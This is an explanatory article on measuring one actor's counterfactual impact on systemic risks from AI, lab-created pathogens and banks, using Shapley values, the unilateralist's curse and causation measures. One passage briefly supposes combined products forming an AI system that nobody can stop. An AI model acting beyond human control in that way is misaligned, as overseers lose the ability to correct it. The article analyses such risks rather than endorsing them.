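# Counterfactual impact of individual actors in systemic risks from dangerous technologies

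## What does it mean to say that one actor makes a difference?

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with one participant and what would have happened without it. The idea comes up in debates over dangerous technologies because such technologies rarely have a single maker. Nine states have nuclear weapons, laboratories in many countries study viruses that could start a pandemic, and several companies compete to train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Each of these participants is an *actor*, which can be a person, company, laboratory or state. Together they create *systemic risk*, a risk of widespread harm that depends on what many actors do and how they affect one another. Assessing one actor's counterfactual impact on that risk means asking whether the danger would fall if that actor stopped.

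Holding a group responsible for a risk does not settle whether any one member makes a difference to it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) polled 272 experts, who laid primary responsibility for most AI risks on the developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies. A developer could accept this and still reply that its own exit would change nothing, because its competitors would carry on. That reply is sometimes correct, depending on what "without the developer" means and how the actors' contributions combine.

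### Without the actor, and then what?

*Shapley values*, an essay on Nuño Sempere's website about sharing out credit among several contributors, gives the usual definition:

Counterfactual impact = V(world with the actor) − V(world without the actor)

V is the value of the outcome. For a danger, a convenient choice of V is the probability of disaster, so an impact of 5 percentage points means the risk is that much higher with the actor than without it.

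The second term is ambiguous because "without the actor" can describe several different worlds. The actor may stop taking part (*removal*). It may stay in the field but slow down or add safeguards while no rival has to do the same (*unilateral restraint*). Or it may leave and another actor may do the work in its place (*replacement*), which is common enough to need separate discussion later.

An actor's estimated impact also depends on whether other actors change what they do in response, as a charity example in the essay shows. The Against Malaria Foundation spends $1 million on bed nets. Had it spent nothing, Britain's aid department would have put $500,000 into the nets, but instead the department spends that money on something half as useful. If the department's behaviour is treated as fixed, the foundation's impact is the full $1 million of nets. If the department's response is included,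 the impact falls to $750,000. It would fall to $500,000 if the department had no other use for its money.

To inform a decision, an estimate of an actor's impact needs to account for how everyone else would adjust to its choice. This kind of estimate is also the hardest to make, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the actor had chosen differently. For AI companies, it requires a theory of how competitors respond, such as the three-company model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026).

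### Four ways in which contributions combine

Suppose for now that the other actors do not adjust. Removing one actor can still have any effect from none to preventing the harm entirely. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian made a related point about computer security using city walls. He distinguished a wall whose strength depends on everyone's total work, a wall that is only as good as its lowest point, and a city with several walls where only the highest one matters. Applying these distinctions to harm instead of protection, and adding thresholds, gives four cases.

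Sometimes any one actor can trigger the harm, as when a single laboratory lets a virus escape. The least careful actor can then undo everyone else's precautions, and Varian showed that such systems become less reliable as the number of actors grows. Removing one actor eliminates its own chance of starting the disaster but leaves the other actors' chances unchanged.

Sometimes individual contributions simply add up, as carbon emissions roughly do. An emitter that stops reduces the total by the amount it was emitting, whether there are ten other emitters or ten thousand.

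Harm may also occur only once contributions reach a threshold. Suppose a disaster requires six contributions and ten actors each make one. The disaster would happen even without any one of them, which is called *overdetermination*, so each actor's counterfactual impact is zero. If exactly six actors contribute, each is *pivotal*, meaning that its conduct decides whether the disaster occurs, given what the others do. Each actor's impact is then the entire disaster, although nothing about the actor itself has changed.

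The essay on Shapley values gives an AI example of overdetermination in which one contribution is enough. Ten people each rebuild GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and release it freely. The full damage of 10 million units is done once the first copy is out. Each of the ten can truthfully say that the other nine would have done it anyway, so their individual counterfactual impacts add up to zero.

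Finally, a harm may occur only if every actor in a chain contributes. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes a hypothetical case in which several groups make products that are harmless alone but combine into an AI system that nobody can stop and nobody meant to build. If every product is necessary, any one group can prevent the harm by staying out. Each group's counterfactual impact is then the full harm, so the impacts of four such groups add up to four times the harm that occurs. The next section covers methods, such as the Shapley value, for dividing the total harm among actors when their counterfactual impacts add up to more or less than that total.

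People disagree about which of these fits advanced AI. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), an economic model of an AI race, considers two possibilities. In its base case, every developer has its own independent chance of causing a disaster. In the alternative, only the winner of the race can cause one, so removing a developer may not reduce the total risk. Suppose three developers have equal chances of winning, and each would cause a disaster 10% of the time if it won. The total risk is 10%, and it stays at 10% if one developer leaves and the other two split its chance of winning. If the one that leaves was unusually careful, with a 2% risk against the others' 10%, its departure raises the total from 7.3% to 10%.

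### The arithmetic when any one actor is enough

In the base case, each of *N* actors independently causes a disaster with probability *p*. The combined risk is worth calculating because intuition is a poor guide to it. Each actor avoids causing a disaster with probability 1 − *p*, so all *N* actors do so with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The risk of at least one disaster is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

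| Risk per actor | Number of actors | Total risk | Total risk with one fewer | Fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 27.1% | 19.0% | 8.1 |
| 10% | 20 | 87.8% | 86.5% | 1.4 |
| 1% | 20 | 18.2% | 17.4% | 0.8 |

The fall in the last column equals *p*(1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1), which is the actor's own risk multiplied by the chance that all the others avoid disaster. With twenty actors at 10% each, the others will probably cause a disaster anyway, so one actor's exit reduces the risk only slightly. With twenty actors at 1% each, the others probably won't, and one exit removes about 83% of the risk that actor would pose alone. An actor's impact therefore shrinks as the others become more likely to cause a disaster without it, and a large number of actors does not by itself make that impact negligible. Overdetermination is the limiting case, in which the others are certain to cause a disaster.

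Each exit also increases the effect of the next. In the row with twenty actors at 10%, one departure lowers the risk by 1.4 percentage points, but ten departures lower it from 87.8% to 65.1%, or 22.7 points, which is well over ten times as much. Yet each of the ten would have been right that leaving alone would barely matter. This is part of the appeal of a *common rule*, a limit that binds every relevant actor at once.

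Biosafety researchers apply the same formula to real data. *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) uses a rate of about 0.2% per laboratory per year, based on four infections that had gone undetected or unreported in registered US laboratories over 2,044 laboratory-years. At that rate, ten laboratories working for ten years on flu strains that spread between mammals would have an 18% chance of at least one escape. If one of the ten closed, the formula would give 16.5%, a fall of 1.7 percentage points, which is most of the 2% risk that the laboratory would pose by itself.

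They also tried a much higher escape rate, 2.4% a year, from a US government assessment of a planned animal-disease facility in Kansas. This raises the ten-year risk to 91%. Closing one laboratory now lowers that risk by about 2.4 points, although that laboratory alone would pose a risk of almost 22%. The escape rate is twelve times higher, but closing one laboratory reduces the risk by about as much as before, because at least one of the other nine would probably have an escape anyway.

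How much a couple of percentage points matter depends on the harm at stake. Klotz and Sylvester put the chance that one infected worker seeds a pandemic at 1% to 30%, and they were considering a pandemic that kills more than 100 million people. At the lower escape rate, closing one laboratory for the decade would then avert very roughly 17,000 to 500,000 deaths in expectation, provided no other laboratory took up its work. These inputs are shaky, since four infections is a small sample and Klotz and Sylvester think the 0.2% is too low, but even 17,000 deaths is a lot for one laboratory.

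The same arithmetic applies to restraint, since the total risk changes in proportion to any one actor's own risk. Cohen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, simulated what happens after one worker catches a virus resembling the original SARS-CoV-2. Testing staff weekly cut the chance of an outbreak of 50 or more people by 29% under pessimistic assumptions and 52% under optimistic ones. If only one laboratory adopted weekly testing, it would therefore reduce the risk of such outbreaks by roughly a third to a half as much as it would by closing, and it could continue its research.

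This reasoning assumes that the actors' risks are independent. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers could justify the safety of advanced AI, rejects that assumption for many AI subsystems at one company, because a developer that catches one failed attempt at causing harm would react, perhaps by withdrawing every system until a fresh review. Companies and laboratories may likewise learn from each other's near misses, and if they do, the formula overstates the total risk. Shared flaws can also link the actors' risks. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of research on AI safety and AI ethics, raises the concern that AI agents with common components could have common vulnerabilities. In the extreme case, where twenty actors with a 10% risk each either all fail from one flaw or all escape it, the total risk is 10% instead of 87.8%, and removing one actor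 does not change it.

### The unilateralist's curse

The same formula applies when *p* is the chance of a mistaken decision instead of the chance of an accident. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which each member can take some far-reaching step alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery or cooling the planet with aerosols. Every member wants only the common good. Each estimates the value of the step, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive.

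Suppose the step is harmful, with a true value of −1, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A given member then wrongly judges the step to be good about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one member does so is about 50% in a group of four and 58% in a group of five, and it approaches 100% as the group grows. The most optimistic member's opinion determines whether the group acts, even though the average opinion in a large group may be excellent. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates the prize wins it and pays too much.

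Thomas Austin, who imported European rabbits to his Australian estate in 1859, is an example of an actor who made a difference. Many others could have imported them but had not. Removing someone who was pessimistic about the idea would not have changed the immediate outcome, while removing Austin would have prevented the import, at least until another enthusiast came along.

The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse. When a project needs everyone's cooperation, the member most pessimistic about it can block it, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can block a resolution with its veto. This helps safety when a dangerous project needs every participant, but hurts it when a safety treaty takes effect only after all its signatories ratify it.

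Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should become less ready to act alone until the group as a whole no longer acts too often, and they describe three ways to do this. Members can share their evidence and reasoning before acting, although this is slow, may spread the very information in dispute, and often fails to resolve the disagreement. A member who cannot consult the others can correct for the curse privately, by estimating the step's probable value on the assumption that everyone else has considered it and decided against it. In their example, where the errors and the true values have the same spread, each member of a group of two should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and each member of a group of four only on an estimate above 1. Members can also keep their own opinions but leave the decision to the law, custom or a majority vote. American microbiologists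 did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to suspend recombinant DNA research until they could settle the safety questions together. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975 produced guidelines.

The strongest objection to the curse, which Bostrom and colleagues raise themselves, is that history is full of lone dissenters who turned out to be right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, though most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, builds its case on that concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that past societies may have deferred to authority so much that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. The second explanation is plausible for science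 before the Enlightenment, but much less so for fields that now reward whoever is first. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* makes the narrower criticism that people wrongly take the curse for a law of group action, when agents who know they are fallible will act more cautiously. That seems right, and the private correction amounts to the same thing, because the curse affects actors who trust their first estimate.

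Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that AI development may be a case of the unilateralist's curse, with the least cautious actor deciding the outcome for all. They cite a 2020 count of 72 research programmes in 37 countries that aimed at general human-level AI, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. The original model fits this case only loosely. Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone seeks the common good and that the step is worth the same whoever takes it, whereas American and Chinese leaders may care a great deal about which country arrives first. That rivalry gives them a reason to press ahead in addition to honest error, so the model probably understates the pressure to proceed. Deferring to national law, the easiest of the remedies, gives little protection here because the curse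 reappears between states, and the state most optimistic about the technology is the most likely to permit it.

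## How is one actor's share measured when causes overlap?

As the GPT-2 example showed, the counterfactual impacts of several actors need not add up to the harm they caused. Suppose two companies contribute to a harm of 100. If either contribution alone was enough to cause the harm, each company has an impact of 0, and the total is 0. If both were necessary, each has an impact of 100, and the total is 200.

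Each figure is correct for one company, but adding them doesn't give the impact of the pair because each is measured against a different alternative, one without the first company and one without the second. The pair's impact is the difference between the actual world and a world with neither company, which is 100 in both cases. This comparison doesn't show how to divide the 100 between the companies, which people often want to do. For example, a regulator may want to charge each company for its part of a risk.

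### The Shapley value

The best-known rule for dividing a joint result is the Shapley value, which Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, traces to Lloyd Shapley's doctoral dissertation of 1953. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, explains it with a thought experiment. The actors join one at a time in a random order, with every order equally likely. An actor's value is the average amount by which it changes the outcome when it joins:

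Shapley value of *i* = (1/*n*!) × Σ [V(*P* ∪ {*i*}) − V(*P*)]

*n* is the number of actors, and *n*! is the number of orders in which they could join. *P* is the group that joined before actor *i* in a given order, V(*P*) is the harm this group would cause by itself, and the sum runs over all orders.

Two companies can join in two orders. If either contribution is enough to cause the harm, the first company to join adds 100 and the second adds 0. If both contributions are necessary, the first adds 0 and the second adds 100. Each company goes first in one of the two orders, so its Shapley value, the average of what it adds across both orders, is 50 in either case.

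Because the shares are the same in both cases, someone who knows only that each company's share is 50 cannot tell whether persuading one company to stop would prevent the harm. It would prevent all of the harm if both companies are needed to cause it, and none if either is enough.

A strong argument for using the Shapley value to divide a total among actors is Shapley's proof that it is the only rule that meets a few simple conditions. The conditions include that the shares add up to the total, that interchangeable actors get equal shares, and that an actor's share in two separate projects combined equals the sum of its shares in each.

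The rule also gives a larger share to actors who are harder to replace. One of Shapley's examples is a market in which a pair of gloves is worth a dollar and a single glove is worth nothing. If one trader has a right glove and two traders have a left glove each, the trader with the right glove gets two thirds of the dollar and the others get a sixth each. With eight left gloves on offer, the trader with the right glove gets eight ninths. A company that alone makes an essential part, and sells it to eight interchangeable builders, would be in the same position. Its Shapley value would be eight ninths of the harm, while its counterfactual impact would be the whole harm and each builder's would be zero.

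Shapley's definition assumes that V(*P*) is what a group can achieve whatever everyone else does, and Serrano notes that the standard theory leaves out cases where outsiders affect a group's result. This is a problem for dangerous technologies because outsiders do affect the result in a technology race. The risk that three AI developers create depends partly on whether two others are pressuring them to move faster, so V for the three has no single value until someone specifies what the other two are doing.

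### Causing a harm without making a difference

Other researchers study whether an actor caused a particular outcome at all. The everyday test is whether the outcome would have happened *but for* the actor's conduct. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, uses a well-known example to show where this test fails. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later, so her throw made no difference to whether it broke. Yet almost everyone would say that Suzy, not Billy, broke it.

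The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl defined *actual causation* to capture that judgement. They describe a situation using variables and equations for how each variable depends on others. Halpern's 2015 version has three conditions. First, the candidate cause and the outcome must both have happened. Second, changing the candidate cause must prevent the outcome when some set of other facts is held fixed as it actually was. Third, the candidate cause must contain nothing superfluous, so "Suzy threw and sneezed" does not count as a cause.

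In the bottle example, we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If Suzy then does not throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. The same test does not make Billy's throw a cause, because Suzy's rock hits the bottle whether or not he throws. Halpern and Pearl's earlier versions of the definition allowed the analyst to imagine other people acting differently, and needed extra restrictions to keep Billy from counting as a cause. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) builds on the 2015 version because that version is the simplest to state and easiest to work with.

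Actual causation depends on the order in which events happened, but the Shapley value does not. In the example of ten people who each release a copy of GPT-2, the first copy does all the damage, so the first person to release it, like Suzy, caused the damage and the other nine caused none. The essay *Shapley values* instead assigns each of the ten a tenth of it, 1 million units, no matter who was first. An investigator reconstructing an incident would want to know who was first, but someone worried that all ten people were willing to release the model may reasonably care less.

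The answer also depends on how the analyst describes the situation. Halpern and Pearl say in *Causes and Explanations* that a causal claim holds only relative to a particular model, and that closely related models can give different results. If the model leaves out whose rock hit the bottle, it can't distinguish Suzy's role from Billy's. The parties to a dispute over a harmful technology could therefore agree on the definition of a cause and still argue over which events belong in the model.

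### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Actual causation is all or nothing. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a scale to it. If an actor is a cause, its degree of responsibility is

1/(*k* + 1)

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes that would make the actor pivotal. An actor that is already pivotal has *k* = 0 and a degree of 1, and an actor that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

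Their main example is an election with eleven voters. If the winner gets six votes to five, each of the six supporters is pivotal and has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the winner gets all eleven, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote decided the result, so each has a degree of 1/6. At 1,001 votes to none, the degree falls to 1/501. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the measure matches, at least qualitatively, how people assign responsibility.

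These degrees measure how far an actor was from being pivotal, so they are not shares and need not sum to 1. The degrees of the six voters in the close election sum to 6, and those of the eleven in the landslide sum to 11/6.

The degree of responsibility can also hide differences between actors. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) objects that it depends only on the size of the smallest group whose change of conduct would have altered the outcome, not on how many such groups an actor belongs to. Suppose one large actor can cause a harm alone, two small actors can cause it together, and all three take part. The harm stops only if the large actor and at least one small actor withdraw. Each of the three needs one other to withdraw before it becomes pivotal, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Their Shapley values are 2/3 for the large actor and 1/6 for each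 small one, which seems to reflect each actor's importance better.

Chockler and Halpern also define a *degree of blame*, which accounts for what the actor knew. It is the actor's average degree of responsibility across the situations it thought possible, weighted by how likely it thought each one. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one rifle has live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. For a company, the result depends heavily on whether one uses the beliefs it held or the beliefs it should have held. Similarly, a doctor who did not know about a drug's well-documented side effects has no blame by the first standard but a lot by the second.

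Chockler and Halpern left intentions and alternative courses of action out of both definitions, though they accept that moral judgements require them. A later section discusses whether an actor can be morally responsible without having made a difference.

### Comparing the measures on one case

If five actors each contribute to a harm and any three contributions would have been enough to cause it, the harm is overdetermined. Each actor's share then depends on which measure is used.

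| Measure | Result for each actor | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual impact | 0 | Would the harm have been smaller if this actor alone had stayed out? |
| Shapley value | 1/5 of the harm | What is this actor's share of the total? |
| Actual causation | Part of a cause | Did this actor's conduct help bring the harm about? |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/3 | How close was this actor to being pivotal? |

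One actor's counterfactual impact is zero because the other four remain, and three are enough to cause the harm. The Shapley value is 1/5 because the third actor to join adds the whole harm, and each actor comes third in a fifth of the possible orders. For the degree of responsibility, *k* = 2 because two other actors would have to drop out before the harm depended on this one. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, any group of three actors is a cause because preventing the harm would require changing the conduct of at least three, and each actor belongs to several such groups.

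The Shapley value also amounts to an estimate of counterfactual impact by someone who knows almost nothing about the other actors, which helps to explain the disagreement over its use. If an actor has to choose before it knows how many of the other four will contribute, it might treat every number from zero to four as equally likely. It will be pivotal if exactly two others contribute, so its chance of being pivotal is 1/5, which equals its Shapley value.

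An actor that knows how likely the others are to contribute can better estimate its own impact. If each of the other four decides independently and has a 50% chance of contributing, the chance that exactly two do so, making the actor's own contribution decisive, is 37.5%. If each has a 90% chance, it is under 5%. The actor's expected impact is almost eight times as large in the first case as in the second, while its Shapley value is one fifth in both.

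### Dividing credit and making decisions

Nuño Sempere, whose website carries *Shapley values*, goes further and proposes using the measure to choose what to do. He argues that people who each maximise their own counterfactual impact can do worse as a group. For example, twenty people might have a choice between a joint project that needs all of them and is worth 100, and separate projects worth 10 each. Each person's counterfactual impact is 100 in the joint project and 10 in a separate one, so they all join and produce 100 in total. Each person's Shapley value is only 5 in the joint project but 10 in a separate one, so if they had compared Shapley values, they would have worked separately and produced 200.

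The example works because all twenty people are still choosing. Suppose instead that nineteen have irrevocably joined. The last person can add 100 by joining or 10 by working alone. Comparing a Shapley share of 5 for joining with 10 for working alone would lead this person to work alone, and the project would fail at a net loss of 90. In the discussion under the online essay *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, defenders of the Shapley value answer that it should count only actors whose decisions are still open. With a single undecided actor, the Shapley value equals the counterfactual impact. That answer is right, but it requires judging which decisions are open, which is much of the work of making a good counterfactual estimate.

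That answer does not resolve a second criticism in the same discussion, which is that Shapley values can lead too many groups to attempt the same project. Suppose three groups with the same goals are considering a project. Success is worth 8, each attempt costs 2, and each has an independent 50% chance of succeeding. The expected net value is 2 for one attempt, 2 for two attempts, and 1 for three. With three groups, each has a Shapley value of 1/3. If each group goes ahead whenever its Shapley value is positive, all three do, even though the third attempt costs 2 and adds only 1 in expected benefit.

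A defender replied that a positive value shows only that acting is better than doing nothing, and that groups should compare it with other uses of their money. This helps when there is a better use, but otherwise a group following the rule would still make a redundant attempt.

For a harm, the equivalent of redundant work is a withdrawal that doesn't reduce the harm. If one of the ten people in the GPT-2 example decides not to release the model, that person's share of the damage falls from 1 million to zero, but the total is still 10 million and the other nine now have about 1.1 million each. The decision reduces the damage only if it influences the others. If all ten reason about their shares in this way, though, nobody releases the model and the damage never occurs. Sempere's approach works best when many people are likely to follow the same reasoning.

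Counterfactual reasoning can also fail, as *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism* illustrates with the first Western COVID-19 vaccines. Suppose three teams each have an independent 50% chance of success. Each team has a 12.5% chance of being the only one to succeed, so the three counterfactual impacts add up to 37.5% of a vaccine's value, although the chance of getting at least one vaccine is 87.5%. The Shapley values, about 29% each, do add up to 87.5%. Suppose also that a vaccine is worth three times the cost of an attempt. Each team then expects to add only 0.375 for every 1 it spends, so all three give up, even though a single attempt would have returned 1.5 on average.

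Each team calculates 12.5% by wrongly forecasting that the other two will certainly try. It cannot assume this if it also expects them to reason as it does. As a critic in the discussion points out, teams with the same goals can talk to each other and choose the best number of attempts without needing Shapley values. Rival companies or states find this much harder because they have different goals and reasons to mislead one another.

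On balance, the critics are right that an actor choosing what to do needs a counterfactual estimate. The Shapley value is better suited to dividing credit, blame or costs afterwards. It can still influence later decisions, because a rule that charges actors according to their shares changes their incentives.

### What an assessor would need to know

Even as a way of dividing credit, the Shapley value requires much more information than a counterfactual estimate, which compares only the outcomes with and without the actor. A full Shapley calculation needs the outcome for every possible group of actors, which means 32 groups for five actors and over a million for twenty.

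Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, argue that charity assessors usually cannot supply this information. It is available in their example of two farmers moving a boulder that neither could move alone. Everyone knows the job takes exactly two people, so dividing the credit is easy. But social change often has a tipping point that nobody can locate in advance. Footbinding in China lasted a thousand years, then ended within a generation once a large enough minority had abandoned it. Campaigners could not have worked out from earlier cases how large that minority had to be, because no other country had the practice.

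Advanced AI raises the same difficulty, since no past case shows how many careful developers it takes to avert a disaster or how many careless ones it takes to cause one. But the argument also counts against counterfactual estimates, because whether an actor is pivotal depends on where the threshold lies. Côté and Steuwer direct most of their criticism at assessors who assume that the next dollar will achieve about as much as the last one. If all the actors are interchangeable, the Shapley value is easier to find than the counterfactual estimate, since each of five identical actors gets a fifth whether the threshold is two or four. The missing information matters most when actors differ, as AI developers do in their caution and resources.

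*Shapley Values II* (2020), a sequel on Sempere's website, acknowledges that the method requires information people lack. It also points out that the shares depend on how the analyst counts the actors, a problem that better data would not fix. In an example from the original essay, a charity's reminders lead to 500,000 extra vaccinations in an Indian state, at clinics the government provides. The charity's share is 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one actor, but drops to about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, even though nobody has done anything differently. Anyone dividing responsibility for an AI system would have to decide whether to count a company, its cloud provider and its investors as one actor or several, because the formula does not determine this.

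### Measuring the importance of a bank

After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, bank regulators wanted the banks that add most to the risk of a general collapse to hold more capital, so they needed a way to compare how much each bank adds.

*Attributing Systemic Risk to Individual Institutions* (Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis, 2010) applies the Shapley value to expected losses in a severe crisis. The resulting shares add up exactly to the risk of the whole system, which is convenient for a regulator who has to divide a total. A bank's share also tends to grow faster than its size. Suppose three banks with assets of 60, 20 and 20 all collapse, and the financial system can absorb losses of 40, so the harm is the remaining 60. The Shapley values are 40 for the large bank and 10 for each small one. The large bank is three times the size of each small bank but has four times the share, because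 it can overwhelm the system alone, while the two small banks together cannot.

*CoVaR* (Adrian and Brunnermeier, 2016) starts from value at risk, a standard measure of the loss that is exceeded only rarely, such as 1% of the time. It calculates this figure for the whole financial system when a particular bank is in distress, and again when the bank is in its normal state. The difference between the two is the bank's score. A forward-looking version, calculated with data from the end of 2006, would have predicted more than a third of the differences that appeared during the financial crisis.

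A bank may have a high CoVaR score because its failure would bring others down, or because it owns the same bad assets as other banks and fails when they do, so CoVaR does not measure counterfactual impact. Adrian and Brunnermeier acknowledge this and regard it as an advantage, since a regulator should worry about banks that fail together. They also point out that if a large, dangerous bank is split into identical copies, each copy scores as high as the original. The copies would all fail at once, so the split makes nobody safer. But the score could badly mislead a regulator who wants to know what would happen if one bank closed.

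The official method, from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international body of bank regulators, scores large banks in five equally weighted categories instead of using either measure. The categories are size, cross-border activity, links with other financial institutions, complexity, and how hard it would be to replace the bank's services. In most categories the score reflects the bank's share of a worldwide total, such as all payments or all lending between banks. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, uses the scores to publish a yearly list of about thirty global systemically important banks. These banks must hold extra capital of 1% to 3.5% of their risk-weighted assets.

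The scores measure how much damage a bank's failure would do, but not how likely the bank is to fail. Regulators can calculate them from figures that banks already report, without modelling the outcome for every possible group of banks. The category for hard-to-replace services comes closest to measuring counterfactual impact, because the failure of a bank that processes payments does less damage if another bank can quickly take over the work.

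## If one actor withdraws, does another take its place?

When one actor withdraws from a dangerous technology and another takes its place, the newcomer brings back some of the risk that the withdrawal removed. This can cancel the benefit of the withdrawal, and a careless enough newcomer can leave everyone worse off than if the first actor had stayed. When a bank fails, by contrast, quick replacement limits the damage.

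### When leaving makes things worse

Take the case in which any one actor can cause a disaster. Let *p*ᵢ be the actor's own chance of causing one in a given period, and *Q* the chance that none of the others does. While the actor stays, the world avoids disaster with probability (1 − *p*ᵢ)*Q*. If it leaves, a substitute appears with probability *r* and has a chance *p*ₛ of causing a disaster, so the probability of avoiding one becomes (1 − *r* *p*ₛ)*Q*. Removing the actor therefore lowers the risk by

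(*p*ᵢ − *r* *p*ₛ) × *Q*

If nobody takes over, *r* is zero and the formula reduces to the earlier one for a single actor's exit. If a substitute is certain to appear and is just as risky, removing the actor does not reduce the risk.

Suppose the actor's own risk is 5% and *Q* is 90%. If it leaves and has no successor, the total risk falls by 4.5 percentage points. With an 80% chance of an equally risky successor, the total risk falls by only 0.9 points. But if the successor's risk would be 10%, *r* *p*ₛ is 8%, which is more than the original actor's 5%, and the total risk rises from 14.5% to 17.2%. When a successor would be twice as dangerous as the original, leaving raises the total risk if the chance of replacement is above 50%.

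A careful company can use this arithmetic to justify staying, and the argument is valid if the inputs are right. But the company usually supplies the inputs itself, and it has reasons to overrate its own precautions and underrate its competitors'. If its true risk in this example were 8% instead of 5%, staying would do no good.

The substitute is often a rival already working in the field. In that case, *Q* already includes the rival's existing risk, so *p*ₛ should cover only the risk that its extra work adds. The formula also holds everyone else's behaviour fixed, but rivals may speed up or slow down when a competitor leaves, as the next section discusses.

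### Delay and prevention

When another actor takes the place of one that withdraws, it usually does so after a delay. A withdrawal prevents the actor's part of the harm if nobody ever replaces that actor, and otherwise only delays it.

Delay has a lasting benefit when a risk builds up year by year. If a laboratory has a 0.2% chance each year of letting a virus escape, closing it two years before an identical one opens permanently avoids about 0.4 percentage points of risk. Other dangers begin when something new arrives, such as the first AI system that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen. Delaying that system gives people more time without the danger, but reduces the eventual risk only if somebody uses the time to prepare.

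The gap between the leader and its closest follower gives a first estimate of the delay. If the leader stops today and the follower is six months behind and keeps its pace, the follower will reach the leader's present level in six months. Later milestones will also be delayed by about six months. The estimate needs correcting if the follower depended on the leader's discoveries or was already catching up.

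Suppose the technology would bring a 10% risk of disaster on arrival, and each year of preparation cuts that risk by a fifth. A three-month delay lowers the risk to about 9.5%, or leaves it at 10% if nobody prepares. If the follower that now arrives first is less careful, with a risk of 12%, three months of preparation lower that only to 11.3%, still above the original 10%. The value of a delay therefore depends mostly on how fast protection improves and on who arrives first. Some protective work may also need access to the technology itself, and a delay would make that work start later.

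### How far behind are the followers in AI?

The most frequently measured gap in AI is between closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted how many days open-weight models took to match closed models' scores. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

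Other estimates are somewhat longer. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index of capabilities. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) calculates a lag of about 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks that models can complete. The estimate depends a good deal on the choice of test. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with private questions. The gap also shrinks with each open release and then grows until the next.

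Even if measured perfectly, the gap between the leading company's model and the best open model is a seriously flawed estimate of the delay from removing that company. The nearest closed competitor would take over the lead, and it may be much closer than the best open model. When Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, came out, it ranked third on one widely used index, according to Interconnects' *Kimi K3*. Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranked above it, so if either company had stopped, the other would already have been at or near the front.

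A departing company's engineers, chips and customers would probably go to its competitors and speed them up, so the gap overestimates the delay in this respect. But it could also underestimate the delay, because followers learn from leaders and might need much longer without somebody to show that a method works. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek caught up quickly by adopting reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had introduced them a few months earlier. Interconnects attributes the success of Moonshot's Kimi K3 to the expansion of known methods and data instead, so Moonshot could perhaps continue for a while with nobody to follow.

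In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that a pause by a single laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" but accomplish much less than a coordinated one (reported in Dawn, 2026). Competitors are close enough that the lead probably would change. But this conclusion is convenient for a company that would rather not stop alone, and a change of front-runner can still raise or lower the risk, depending on how careful the new one is.

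### Would someone else have made the discovery?

Older evidence on replacement comes from science, where different people have often made the same discovery independently. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 such cases, including calculus and natural selection, and concluded that inventions depend more on the state of knowledge than on any particular genius. Merton (1961), in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery*, examined 264 cases. Two people had made the discovery in 179 of them, three in 51, and four or more in the rest.

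Merton found that about a fifth of these discoveries came within a year of each other, but about a third were ten years or more apart. Removing the first discoverer in one of those slower cases might have delayed the discovery by a decade.

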